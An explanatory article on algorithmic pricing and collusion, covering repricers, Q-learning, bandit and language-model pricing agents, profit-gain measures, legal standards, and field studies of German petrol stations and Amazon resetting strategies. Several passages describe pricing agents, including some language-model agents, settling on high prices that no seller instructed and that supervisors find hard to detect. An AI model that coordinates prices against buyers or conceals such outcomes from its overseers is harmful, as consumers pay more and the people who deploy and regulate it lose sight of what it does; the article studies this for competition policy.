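# What autonomous pricing agents reveal about oversight of AI acting in markets

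## What is a pricing agent, and when does a high price count as collusion?

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set or recommend prices, often in real time and from data on demand, stock and competitors' prices. Airlines, hotels and retailers have priced this way for decades, according to *AI and collusion* (2026), a review by Britain's competition authority, the CMA. Online marketplaces then brought the practice to small sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research which found that by 2015 more than a third of the vendors in a sample of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices. In Canada, over 60 companies offer pricing software or related services, according to the Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025).

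A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's prices without a person approving each one. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mention commerce tools that fall just short of this, in which an AI agent prepares a price change and a human operator approves it. The difference is small in practice, since an operator who approves hundreds of changes a day exercises little judgment over each one.

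Competition authorities worry that pricing agents working for two rival sellers may settle on high prices that neither seller asked for. Competition law developed to deal with people who meet and make deals, so it fits this case badly.

### Four kinds of pricing software

The simplest pricing agents follow fixed rules. Marketplace sellers use tools called repricers, which follow instructions such as "if a rival is cheaper, match its price; otherwise leave the price alone." Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, built a laboratory copy of the dashboards sellers use to write such rules. The user picks a starting price, a rule for when the seller holds the "Buy Box" (the slot in which a marketplace displays the winning offer), a rule for when it does not, and a rule for what happens at the highest and lowest allowed price. Even with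 nine possible prices, these choices combine into 67,068 distinct strategies. None of these strategies learns, so a bad rule stays in place until a person rewrites it. Rule-based tools are still far more common in online retail than more sophisticated ones.

A learning algorithm revises its own pricing rule. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) divides such software into two parts. One part assigns a price to each situation, such as the prices both sellers charged in the last round. The other changes those assignments based on the profits that follow. The algorithm must occasionally try a price that looks worse than its current choice, because it can't otherwise learn whether that price is better. Much of the research uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has done in each situation.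 Q-learning is slow because it updates one cell of the table at a time.

A language-model agent uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to make its decisions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told a model in everyday language to maximise a firm's long-term profit, without telling it how, and let it see past prices and its own sales. Bichler and colleagues point out that no formula defines success for such an agent. The goal is in its written instructions, which it receives along with whatever memory and market history the deployer (the company or person that puts the agent to work) supplies. The agent also needs no long training period in the market where it will operate, which removes one of the main obstacles to using learning algorithms in business. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace,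 Xianyu, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

Pricing software is shared when one vendor's tool recommends or sets prices for several competing sellers, whether it uses rules, statistical forecasts or machine learning. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) reports a distinction that the French and German competition authorities draw between sharing code and sharing data. Competitors share code when the same or a similar method sets all their prices. They share data when, for example, the tool draws on confidential figures from each of them. The two often occur together, and either can align prices even if the sellers never communicate. Hillenbrand and colleagues observe that vendors have incentives of their own, since a marketplace that earns sales commissions gains from higher prices and an independent vendor keeps its subscribers by keeping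 them profitable.

### The competitive price, the monopoly price and the profit gain

Suppose two shops sell an identical product that costs each of them 10, and every buyer goes to the cheaper shop. If both charge 20, they split the customers. One shop then drops to 19 and takes all of them, the other drops to 18, and the cuts continue until the price is near 10, where a further cut would mean selling at a loss. The competitive price is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Economists call this the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and this kind of rivalry Bertrand competition. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both shops would charge. Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, whatever caused it.

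When products differ, some buyers will pay extra for the one they prefer, so the competitive price is above cost and a high margin is not evidence that competition has failed. If the products were identical, the competitive price would equal cost. In the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, where products differ, the competitive price is about 47 per cent above cost, and the monopoly margin is roughly twice the competitive one.

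Harrington gives an example small enough to hold in the head. Two firms each choose a low or a high price:

| | Firm II: low price | Firm II: high price |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm I: low price** | I earns 2, II earns 2 | I earns 6, II earns 1 |
| **Firm I: high price** | I earns 1, II earns 6 | I earns 4, II earns 4 |

Each firm earns more with the low price, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 2, although both would rather have 4.

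To compare results across markets, researchers use the profit gain, written Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means that the sellers earn what they would under competition, and a Δ of 1 means that they earn as much as a monopolist would. If Harrington's firms averaged 3.5 each, Δ would be (3.5 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 0.75. Δ can fall below 0 when sellers price under the competitive level. A small positive value may reflect only rounding. The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues could choose from only 15 prices, and rounding the competitive price up to the next one on the list produces a Δ of about 0.12. Because Δ is based on profits, which barely change when a price is already close to the monopoly level, a Δ of 0.9 can go with a price some way below that level.

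### Why repeated dealing can keep prices high

Sellers who compete only once do best by undercutting each other, but sellers who compete repeatedly have a reason not to. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission, gives the standard explanation. Every seller charges a high price as long as all the others do, and if anyone undercuts, everyone returns to the competitive price for good.

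Let C be a seller's profit per round while the high price holds, D the one-off profit from undercutting, and N the profit per round once cooperation has broken down. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a seller puts on the next round: with δ = 0.9, a euro in the next round is worth 90 cents now. A seller that sticks to the high price earns

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns D once and N ever after, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Sticking to the high price is at least as good when C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), and this rearranges to

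δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

Suppose two sellers share a profit of 100. Each gets 50 by cooperating (C = 50), the whole 100 by undercutting slightly (D = 100), and nothing once the price has fallen to cost (N = 0). The condition is δ ≥ (100 − 50)/(100 − 0) = 1/2. With three sellers, each gets 33.3 by cooperating but can still get 100 by undercutting, so δ must be at least 2/3. For n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n. If δ is 0.6, two sellers can sustain the monopoly price but three cannot.

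Punishment can be temporary, but a shorter punishment deters undercutting only if firms are more patient. In Harrington's table, a firm that undercuts gains 2 today (6 instead of 4). One round of low prices in return costs it 2 tomorrow (2 instead of 4), but because tomorrow's money counts for less, undercutting is still profitable. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter it if δ is at least about 0.62, and permanent punishment is enough if δ is at least 1/2. A firm follows a reward-punishment strategy when it responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own prices for a while and then returning to high ones.

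Sellers that use pricing software will seldom be too impatient to meet these thresholds. If δ reflects only the interest rate, a threshold of 1/2 corresponds to interest of 100 per cent per round. For sellers who reprice daily and borrow at 10 per cent a year, δ is about 0.9997. Collusion can still fail if rivals don't notice a price cut, if the punishment doesn't hurt enough, or if carrying it out isn't in the punisher's own interest. New competitors can also enter and spoil the arrangement, which gets harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows.

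Even when the condition holds and a high price can last, sellers may never arrive at one. In the game that Hillenbrand and colleagues study, every price from the lowest to the highest, including the competitive one, can persist as an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting which outcome a particular industry will reach. Economists therefore turned to experiments, first testing whether Q-learning algorithms reach high prices unaided.

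### What "collusion" means to economists and to courts

Rivals collude explicitly when they keep prices high through agreement or communication, and tacitly when they do so only by reacting to each other's prices. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that tacit collusion need not involve any collusion in the legal sense. Algorithmic collusion is a newer and looser term for prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Fish and colleagues take this meaning from Ibrahim Abada and co-authors, who deliberately kept it broad because they thought a precise definition premature. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal overtones. These terms can refer to three things that need not occur together: a high price, a high price that sellers sustain with reward-punishment strategies, and an unlawful agreement.

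Many economists reserve "collusion" for prices that a reward-punishment strategy sustains. Harrington defines it this way and points out that a government price floor also yields prices above the competitive level, but without collusion. Algorithms can also raise prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment, by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learning algorithms raised prices by holding back output. The effect was even larger when the algorithms were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions. Without memory, they could not punish a rival for cutting its price, so those high prices probably came from a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues think the difference matters because a firm would soon drop software that falls far short of its best strategy. It has no such reason to drop software that is already doing about as well as it can against its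 rival.

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports an objection from Abada and co-authors that the harm comes from the price buyers pay, whatever strategy or learning process lies behind it.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) raises a more technical challenge by proving that high prices can arise without threats or incompetence. In its model, one seller uses a learning algorithm with low regret, meaning that, in hindsight, a different pricing rule would have earned it little more. A second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution, which cannot contain a threat because it never responds to the first seller's prices. The second seller can choose a distribution to which the learner's best reply is a high price. Both then earn a substantial share of what a monopolist would, and for some learning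 algorithms neither could do better by switching to different software. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a related result for Q-learning, where high prices can lock in without punishment, and concludes that tests which look for punishment can miss such cases. These results concern stylised markets, but they show that a high price without threats need not be a mistake that competition will soon correct. The strict definition still identifies one important way in which high prices last, but it is too narrow to serve as a measure of harm.

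The legal test for collusion differs from the economic one. Harrington describes a chain in which communication leads to collusion and collusion leads to supracompetitive prices. American law applies to the first link. Firms break the law by agreeing to limit competition, and in practice a court will want evidence that they communicated. Collusion in the economist's sense is legal in itself, and so is the high price. European law also looks for a meeting of minds, and the OECD notes that parallel pricing without any contact is generally lawful across the G7.

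Judges have practical reasons for this. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable but that a workable remedy is close to impossible to devise, because a court can hardly order a firm to set prices without regard to how its competitors will react. It is also hard to prove why two firms raised their prices. When one petrol station raises its price and the station opposite follows, both may be passing on a rise in the cost of crude oil, or the second may have accepted an invitation from the first to raise prices. The prices look alike in both cases, and a court cannot observe what the managers were thinking, but it can examine evidence of communication.

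Identical prices can be legal or illegal, depending on whether the sellers agreed to set them. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had illegally agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. If two learning algorithms had arrived at the same prices by trial and error, with no contact between the sellers, there would have been no agreement to prosecute.

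When a pricing agent sets a high price that nobody asked for, its supervisor has a difficult problem because there is no forbidden instruction to delete and no message between rivals to find. In Harrington's opening example, a manager cannot predict what her software will charge and sees only that profits have gone up, which is what she bought it for. She has little reason to ask whether the software is competing well or has stopped competing.

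## Do learning algorithms raise prices without being told to?

Some learning algorithms settle on high prices in simulated markets without being told to, although most that researchers have tested do not. The best-known evidence comes from Q-learning, and much of the dispute over that evidence is about how the algorithm learns.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with one row for each situation it can face and one column for each price it can charge. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers each choose from 15 prices, and a situation is the pair of prices they charged in the previous round. Each seller's table therefore has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit the seller will earn if it charges that price in that situation and then charges the price with the highest estimate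 in every later round.

After each round the algorithm updates a single cell, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged, π is the profit earned in that round, and s′ is the resulting situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the row for s′, which is the algorithm's current estimate of what the future is worth from there. The discount factor δ is the weight on the next round. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest result gets relative to the value already in the cell.

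Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best value in the next row is 5.20. With δ = 0.95, the new evidence comes to 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24. With α = 0.15, the cell moves to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04.

The rival's reactions affect the table's values through the δ term. If a price cut earns a lot today but leads to a situation in which the rival charges low prices, the low values in that situation's row lower the value of the cut. This happens even if the programmer writes nothing about rivals or retaliation.

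The algorithm picks a price at random in round t with probability e^(−βt), so that it keeps testing prices that look worse. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest value in the row. Every choice is random at the start, and β sets how quickly random choices become less frequent. With β = 0.00001, the algorithm still picks at random in 37 per cent of rounds after 100,000 rounds, and in 5 per cent after 300,000.

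In a stable environment, a single learner's table provably converges to the right values under certain conditions. There is no such guarantee for two learners, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Researchers therefore have to run the algorithms to find out whether they settle and what they settle on.

### The main experiment

Calvano and colleagues gave both sellers a unit cost of 1, which put the competitive price at about 1.47 and the monopoly price a little above 1.9. The 15 prices ranged from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and δ was 0.95. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of 100 values of α and 100 values of β. They treated a session as settled once neither algorithm's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row.

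Nearly all sessions settled. Settling took 850,000 rounds on average at the midpoint of the grid, and between about 400,000 and several million across the whole grid. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent everywhere on the grid. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

The researchers then looked closely at one combination (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), where the gain averaged 85 per cent. Just over a quarter of those sessions ended with both sellers charging the same constant price. In the rest, the sellers charged different prices or cycled through several.

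### Punishment or failed learning?

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the algorithms had learned to collude or had learned badly. In sessions that had settled, they forced one algorithm to undercut the other for one round, then let both follow their own tables again.

Both algorithms had been charging 1.78. In the round after the forced cut, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The algorithm that had undercut also priced low in that round, even though its rival's last price had been high. Both then returned to their original prices over the next five to seven rounds. The forced cut cost the undercutting algorithm 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small forced cut, both algorithms priced below the cut itself, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to their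 earlier level.

The profit gain also shrinks in conditions where collusion should fail in theory. When the discount factor δ was 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the gain was 16 per cent, and rounding to the nearest available price could explain 12 of those points. Algorithms with no memory of past prices could not punish each other, and their gain was only slightly larger than rounding would produce. So the same software prices almost competitively when punishment is impossible or has little effect.

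Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute this reading. They rebuilt the market with only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, so that they could check every possible pair of strategies. Three pairs are in equilibrium:

- Both sellers always charge the low price.
- Both charge the high price until someone undercuts, and the low price for ever after.
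- Both charge the high price if they charged the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise.

Only the second and third involve punishment. In 1,000 simulated sessions, about 43 per cent ended in one of those two, and just over half ended in no equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so a substantial share of the high pricing occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

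They also show that the forced-cut test can mislead. For example, one seller might charge the low price only after it has undercut the other, and the second seller only after the first has undercut it. If the test forces the first seller to cut its price, both charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one, as if they were enforcing an arrangement. But the second seller could undercut the first forever without any response, so they are not enforcing one.

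Pairs as lopsided as this can't be common in the 15-price market. If they were, forcing one of the two sellers to cut its price would have been profitable about half the time in those sessions, and Calvano and colleagues found that it hardly ever was. Den Boer and colleagues accept that their two-price results don't settle what happens with 15 prices. Punishment most likely supports the high prices in many sessions, but nobody has counted how many.

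### More sellers and less tidy markets

Calvano and colleagues changed their market in one respect at a time. The table gives the average profit gain in each case.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| Demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
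| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

The figures for three and four sellers probably understate what Q-learning can do. With four sellers the table has more than 750,000 cells, and because β stayed the same, the algorithms visited each cell far less often. When the researchers let the algorithms experiment more in the three-seller case, the gain rose to nearly 75 per cent. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, although some later experiments found more of it.

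Random entry and exit weakened collusion the most. Punishments became mild, undercutting was often profitable, and fewer than 10 per cent of sessions ended in equilibrium. The experiments introduced these complications separately, whereas real markets combine several of them.

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied sellers that take turns setting prices. Each seller holds its price for two rounds and responds to its rival's current price. Klein's Q-learning algorithms could reach collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly ended in uneven price cycles, still above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues question the set-up because pricing software can change a price at any moment, and the commitment to hold it may itself make coordination easier.

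### Does the learning take too long to matter?

In 2018 the average product price on Amazon reportedly changed every ten minutes, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*. At that pace, 850,000 rounds of price changes would take about 16 years.

Den Boer and colleagues base the objection on the seller's goal of maximising total discounted profit. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, everything a seller earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to that total. During those 165 rounds the algorithm is still experimenting almost all the time. Even with the fastest-fading exploration in the grid, it uses its table to choose a price less than once on average. Its profit in that period therefore depends on the list of prices it draws from. Random prices from the list that Calvano and colleagues used earn 27 per cent more than competitive profit, because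 most of that list lies above the competitive price, while random prices from a list centred on the competitive price earn 22 per cent less.

But the figure of 165 rounds depends on the choice of δ. At ordinary interest rates, a δ of 0.95 would suit a seller that reprices once or twice a year. Software that reprices every ten minutes has a δ extremely close to 1, so its owner does care about profits in round 400,000.

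Den Boer and colleagues anticipated this reply and tested higher values of δ. In their two-price market, the collusive equilibria disappeared as δ approached 1. In the 15-price market, the profit gain declined but stayed between 70 and 90 per cent, and it fell much further when they centred the price list on the competitive price. Making the algorithms more patient therefore doesn't completely save the result. Also, no retailer would let software charge largely random prices for years in the hope of a reward.

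Firms could avoid this by training their software before using it. Calvano and colleagues point to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that trained against itself for weeks before it played professionals. To test how much training carries over, they took algorithms that had settled on a strategy with one partner, gave them new partners and switched off random experimenting. The profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20, so most of what the algorithms had learned was specific to the old partner. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

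This is only a partial answer, because a tenth of 850,000 rounds still takes more than a year and a half at one price change every ten minutes. The test also changed the partner but kept the same customers, and den Boer and colleagues argue that a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites work by Nicolas Eschenbaum and co-authors, who found that collusion breaks down when algorithms move from the training market to a different one. But profits in the original experiment began to rise long before the algorithms settled, so a seller might see some benefit well before 850,000 rounds.

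### Why would rivals choose the same algorithm?

The two sellers in the main experiment started running the same algorithm at the same time, with the same α, β, price list and starting table. The price list and starting table depended on customer demand, which the sellers were not supposed to know. The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science* in June 2026, concludes that such close synchronisation suggests the sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement.

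Some of these similarities matter less than others. Den Boer and colleagues themselves expect that rivals could choose α and β separately, within reason, without much effect. Calvano and colleagues tried several other starting tables, and the profit gain stayed well above 70 per cent. Timing looks more important. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that when only one algorithm in a colluding pair is retrained, it learns to exploit the other. Competitors that subscribe to the same vendor's software may run the same algorithm without discussing it.

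Even so, a firm choosing its software independently would want to know how it performs against a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard algorithm that shifts gradually towards prices that have earned well. Exp3 does not use the rival's prices or estimate future reactions. The table shows the first seller's profit gain, measured on discounted profit over the whole run, not just after the algorithms have settled. A discount factor (δ) of 0.9999 corresponds to daily repricing at an interest rate of 3.7 per cent a year.

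| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses Q-learning** | 49% | 26% |
| **Seller uses Exp3** | 62% | 37% |

Exp3 earns a seller more than Q-learning does, whichever of the two its rival uses. The sellers would both earn more if they both used Q-learning than if they both used Exp3, but neither has a reason to choose Q-learning alone. The choice of algorithm has the same structure as the choice between a high and a low price in Harrington's example.

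This comparison puts Q-learning at a disadvantage because it covers only about 85,000 rounds. By the end, the Q-learning algorithm was still choosing at random about 70 per cent of the time, so Exp3 was beating an algorithm that had not finished training. Calvano and colleagues calculated that a fully trained algorithm leaves its rival little to exploit. In their representative setting, even a perfect reply would have earned only about 0.2 per cent more on average. The retraining result in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* seems to conflict with that claim. But the objection still applies to the training period, which a firm has to get through first.

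Den Boer and colleagues think algorithmic collusion is possible. They cite *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* (Meylahn and den Boer, 2022) as a demonstration that someone can build an algorithm capable of it. They argue that software that colludes with willing rivals and still competes well against others would probably need one component to look for a collusive price, another to compete, and a third to choose between them. A programmer who writes those components has told the software to collude if it can. To show that algorithms collude unprompted, den Boer and colleagues want evidence from markets where demand is random and unknown and sellers start at different times. They also want the algorithm to perform well against reasonable competitors, and researchers to measure its profits as a firm would.

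### Most other learners compete

Q-learning is only one way to learn prices, and there is little evidence that sellers use it much. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, by Durmann, Oberlechner and Bichler, studies bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit on the price they charged. The 2026 journal version proves a result about mean-based algorithms, a family that almost never charges a price whose average past profit is clearly below that of another price. If all sellers use such algorithms and face the same costs and demand, prices end up at or very near the competitive level. The proof covers markets where the cheapest seller takes every customer and markets where demand changes linearly with prices. It allows for random noise in profits and for sellers that start at different times.

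The reasoning is easiest to follow when the cheapest seller makes every sale. The highest available price is never the best response, whatever a rival charges, because if both sellers charged it, either could earn more by charging slightly less. That price earns less on average than lower ones, so the algorithms stop charging it. The next price down is then the highest in use, and they drop it for the same reason. This continues until the price is close to cost.

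The same researchers simulated four common bandit algorithms, including versions not covered by the proof. Three priced competitively. The fourth, UCB (upper confidence bound), priced above the competitive level, but only when it played against a copy of itself. UCB takes each price's average profit, adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has seldom tried, and charges the price with the highest total. Because this rule involves almost no randomness, two copies can end up trying the same prices at the same time. Each then learns how profitable a high price is when its rival charges it too, but learns little about undercutting. Earlier work by Karsten Hansen and co-authors had traced high prices under UCB to this kind of correlated experimenting. The high prices don't depend on punishing a rival for undercutting, since the algorithm never sees the rival's price. The effect varied a lot between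 runs and was much weaker with more than three sellers.

Bichler and colleagues tested the pattern on a larger scale. They ran seven standard learning algorithms in every possible pairing, including each against itself, for ten million rounds. The sellers' products were identical, and the cheaper seller took all the customers. When one of the algorithms, UCB (upper confidence bound), played against itself, prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest price allowed. Prices ended at competitive levels in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB and in 5 of the 7 with it.

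One of the seven was PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that, like Q-learning, aims at long-run reward. When competing against itself, it moved towards the competitive price both in this market and in one with differentiated products, so aiming at long-run reward is not enough to produce high prices. Identical products cannot explain all of the difference either, because Q-learning still reached a profit gain above 77 per cent when Calvano and colleagues made the products perfect substitutes.

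Some of the seven algorithms used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. When both sellers had such an algorithm, they reached the competitive price within 10,000 rounds. When neither did, the median was 600,000 rounds, about as long as Q-learning takes to collude. The objection about time therefore also applies to the reassuring results, because buyers could pay more than the competitive price for years while simple algorithms are still finding it. Language-model agents adapt much faster, and in the same study some of them kept prices high in this market.

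### Learning traders in financial markets

Slow learning is less of an obstacle where trading is fast. Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions can happen within days or hours in financial markets, although they warn that their model of shops and customers doesn't apply directly to those markets.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 working paper by Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji, models a market with several traders. Each has private information about an asset's value and uses Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Heavy trading moves the price and reveals their information, so the traders earn most as a group if they all hold back. In the simulations, they learned to do this in two ways, without any agreement or communication.

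Trading algorithms can keep profits high through a form of punishment. When the market price suggests that one of them has traded too aggressively, the others also trade aggressively for a while, which wipes out the profit from cheating. This works only if the price is a fairly clear signal of what the informed traders did. When random trading by others obscures that signal, high profits can still arise from a bias in learning. If an aggressive trade happens to coincide with bad luck, the algorithm assigns it a low value and stops trying it before it can find out that the loss was a fluke. If all the algorithms learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, which raises their profits. A supervisor who searched for retaliation would detect only the first mechanism.

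## What happened to prices when real sellers adopted pricing software?

Prices rose in some markets after sellers adopted pricing software and fell in others. The reasons are harder to determine because companies rarely disclose which software they use. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) cite this secrecy as a key reason for the lack of field evidence.

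Even basic data on adoption are patchy. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Calzolari and Hanspach in which 27 per cent of companies that sell repricing tools reported that their algorithms are self-learning. *The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses job advertisements to track the spread of AI pricing work, and finds that adoption is associated with growth in markups. Markups can grow because a firm has cut its costs or forecasts demand better, so this association reveals little about competition, though studies of single markets can reveal more.

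### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. According to trade publications, AI pricing software arrived in this market in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore inferred adoption from how each station set its prices.

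According to a 2023 summary by Clark and Ershov, two of the four authors, the researchers looked for sudden breaks in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They then found the week of the sharpest break in each. Because a single break could have many causes, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its sharpest breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

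A simple comparison of adopters with other stations would mislead. An ambitious manager, for example, might buy the software and also find other ways to raise margins (the gap between the retail and wholesale price). The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, something that makes a station more likely to adopt but should not otherwise affect its margin. A high share suggests that headquarters was subsidising or supporting the software, and headquarters is unlikely to have done so because of conditions at one station.

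Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. The published abstract gives no percentages, and the estimates moved as the paper developed:

| Version | Rise in margin after adoption | Rise where every station in the market adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2020 | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
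| Draft, December 2020 | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Summary, June 2023 | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| Talk by Ershov, July 2024 | not given | 30% (two or three stations) |

The pattern is more consistent across versions of the paper than the size of the rise. The later versions can fairly be read as showing a rise of 30 to 40 per cent. In the December 2020 draft, the rise was 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre.

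The most persuasive part of the study is the comparison with stations that had no rival in their postcode. If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, it should have raised them at these stations too, but their margins did not change significantly. The software seems to have raised margins by changing how stations competed.

The authors also argue that the algorithms learned to collude. In the December 2020 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, which would fit a slow learning process. Stations in those markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, from which the rival's algorithm could learn that undercutting is unprofitable. They did not become more likely to follow a price rise.

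This part of the argument is weaker. A station that changes its price ten times a day makes fewer than 4,000 changes in a year, while the Q-learning algorithms of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. Commercial tools start from historical data and may learn much faster, but we can't tell from the delay alone what they learned. The draft's data also end in December 2018, only about 18 months after most stations adopted the software, so they cover little of the period of high margins. A fixed instruction to match any price cut would also produce the same quick responses without any learning.

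The instrument could also mislead if a brand's headquarters changed its whole pricing policy when it introduced the software, because the software's estimated effect would then include the effect of the policy. The researchers tried a different instrument, the quality of local broadband, because cloud-based software needs a good connection. It gave similar but somewhat larger estimates, which makes a change in brand policy a less likely explanation.

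Fast repricing alone can weaken competition, because undercutting is profitable only until rivals respond. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that online retailers differ widely in how quickly they can reprice. For the same products, a retailer that repriced daily charged 10 per cent more than the retailer with the fastest technology, and those that repriced weekly charged about 30 per cent more. In their model, these differences in speed can raise prices without collusion. Unequal speed doesn't explain the German results well, though, because margins did not change where only one of two stations had adopted pricing software.

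### Price wars and resets on Amazon

Researchers can see much more of what the software does on online marketplaces, where most repricing tools follow fixed rules. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, *Management Science*) used data from Amazon sellers who had signed up with a repricing company. It followed the same offers before and after a seller switched the tool on, and controlled for marketplace-wide price changes on each date.

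Sellers who started using a repricing tool cut their prices by 16.93 per cent, and market prices fell by 9.67 per cent. Sellers' own prices were about 7 per cent lower on the first day, but the Buy Box price had not yet moved. Sixty days later it was about 9 per cent lower. Prices had been flat in the two weeks before sellers adopted the tool, so the sellers were probably not already in a price war.

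One would expect this from software that undercuts the cheapest rival by a cent. It wins sales from sellers who rarely check their prices. When two such tools compete, they drive the price down until one reaches its minimum. Vendors responded by adding "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow.

In a simple example of a reset, two sellers of an identical product have no costs and take turns changing their prices. Buyers purchase 20 − p units at price p, always from the cheaper seller, so a monopolist would charge 10. Each seller's tool undercuts the other's price by 1, but one tool is set to jump to 16 whenever undercutting would bring its price down to 4.

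1. The resetting seller jumps to 16. It sells nothing in that round, because its rival still charges 5.
2. The rival's tool follows its usual rule, one less than the competitor, and moves up to 15.
3. The resetting seller goes to 14, the rival to 13, and so on. Each takes all the customers in turn.
4. When the rival reaches 5, the next cut would be to 4. The resetting seller jumps back to 16, and the cycle starts again.

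Although the price falls in almost every round, buyers pay an average of 10 during the downward phase, which is exactly the monopoly price. Over the full cycle of 12 rounds, the two sellers together earn 89 per cent of what a monopolist would. The resetting seller earns 38 a round and its rival earns 50, because the rival never has to give up a round of sales. Both earn far more than they would if the price fell to cost. Musolff proves more generally that if profit falls equally on either side of the monopoly price, the average price during the downward phase equals the monopoly price.

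Resetting worked in practice in markets with fewer than six serious competitors. After a seller adopted a resetting strategy, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. The seller's own highest price jumped immediately, while the Buy Box price was about 3 per cent higher after 30 days and 8 per cent higher after 90. In more crowded markets, the effect on competitors was weaker and less clear. One possible reason, based on the model, is that when several sellers are all undercutting the lowest price, they keep reacting to each other and ignore the seller that has raised its price.

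These cycles can occur without any threat of punishment, because the rival follows the price up under its own pricing rule. They require one seller who resets and one who only undercuts. Two sellers who only undercut drive the price down to cost, and Musolff shows that two resetting sellers do too, since each gains by setting its range slightly below the other's. If a share γ of sellers only undercut and the rest reset, a random pair contains one of each with probability 2γ(1 − γ), which is at most one half. So in this model the long-run average price can be no higher than the midpoint between cost and the monopoly price. That could still be a large increase in a marketplace where sellers had been pricing near cost.

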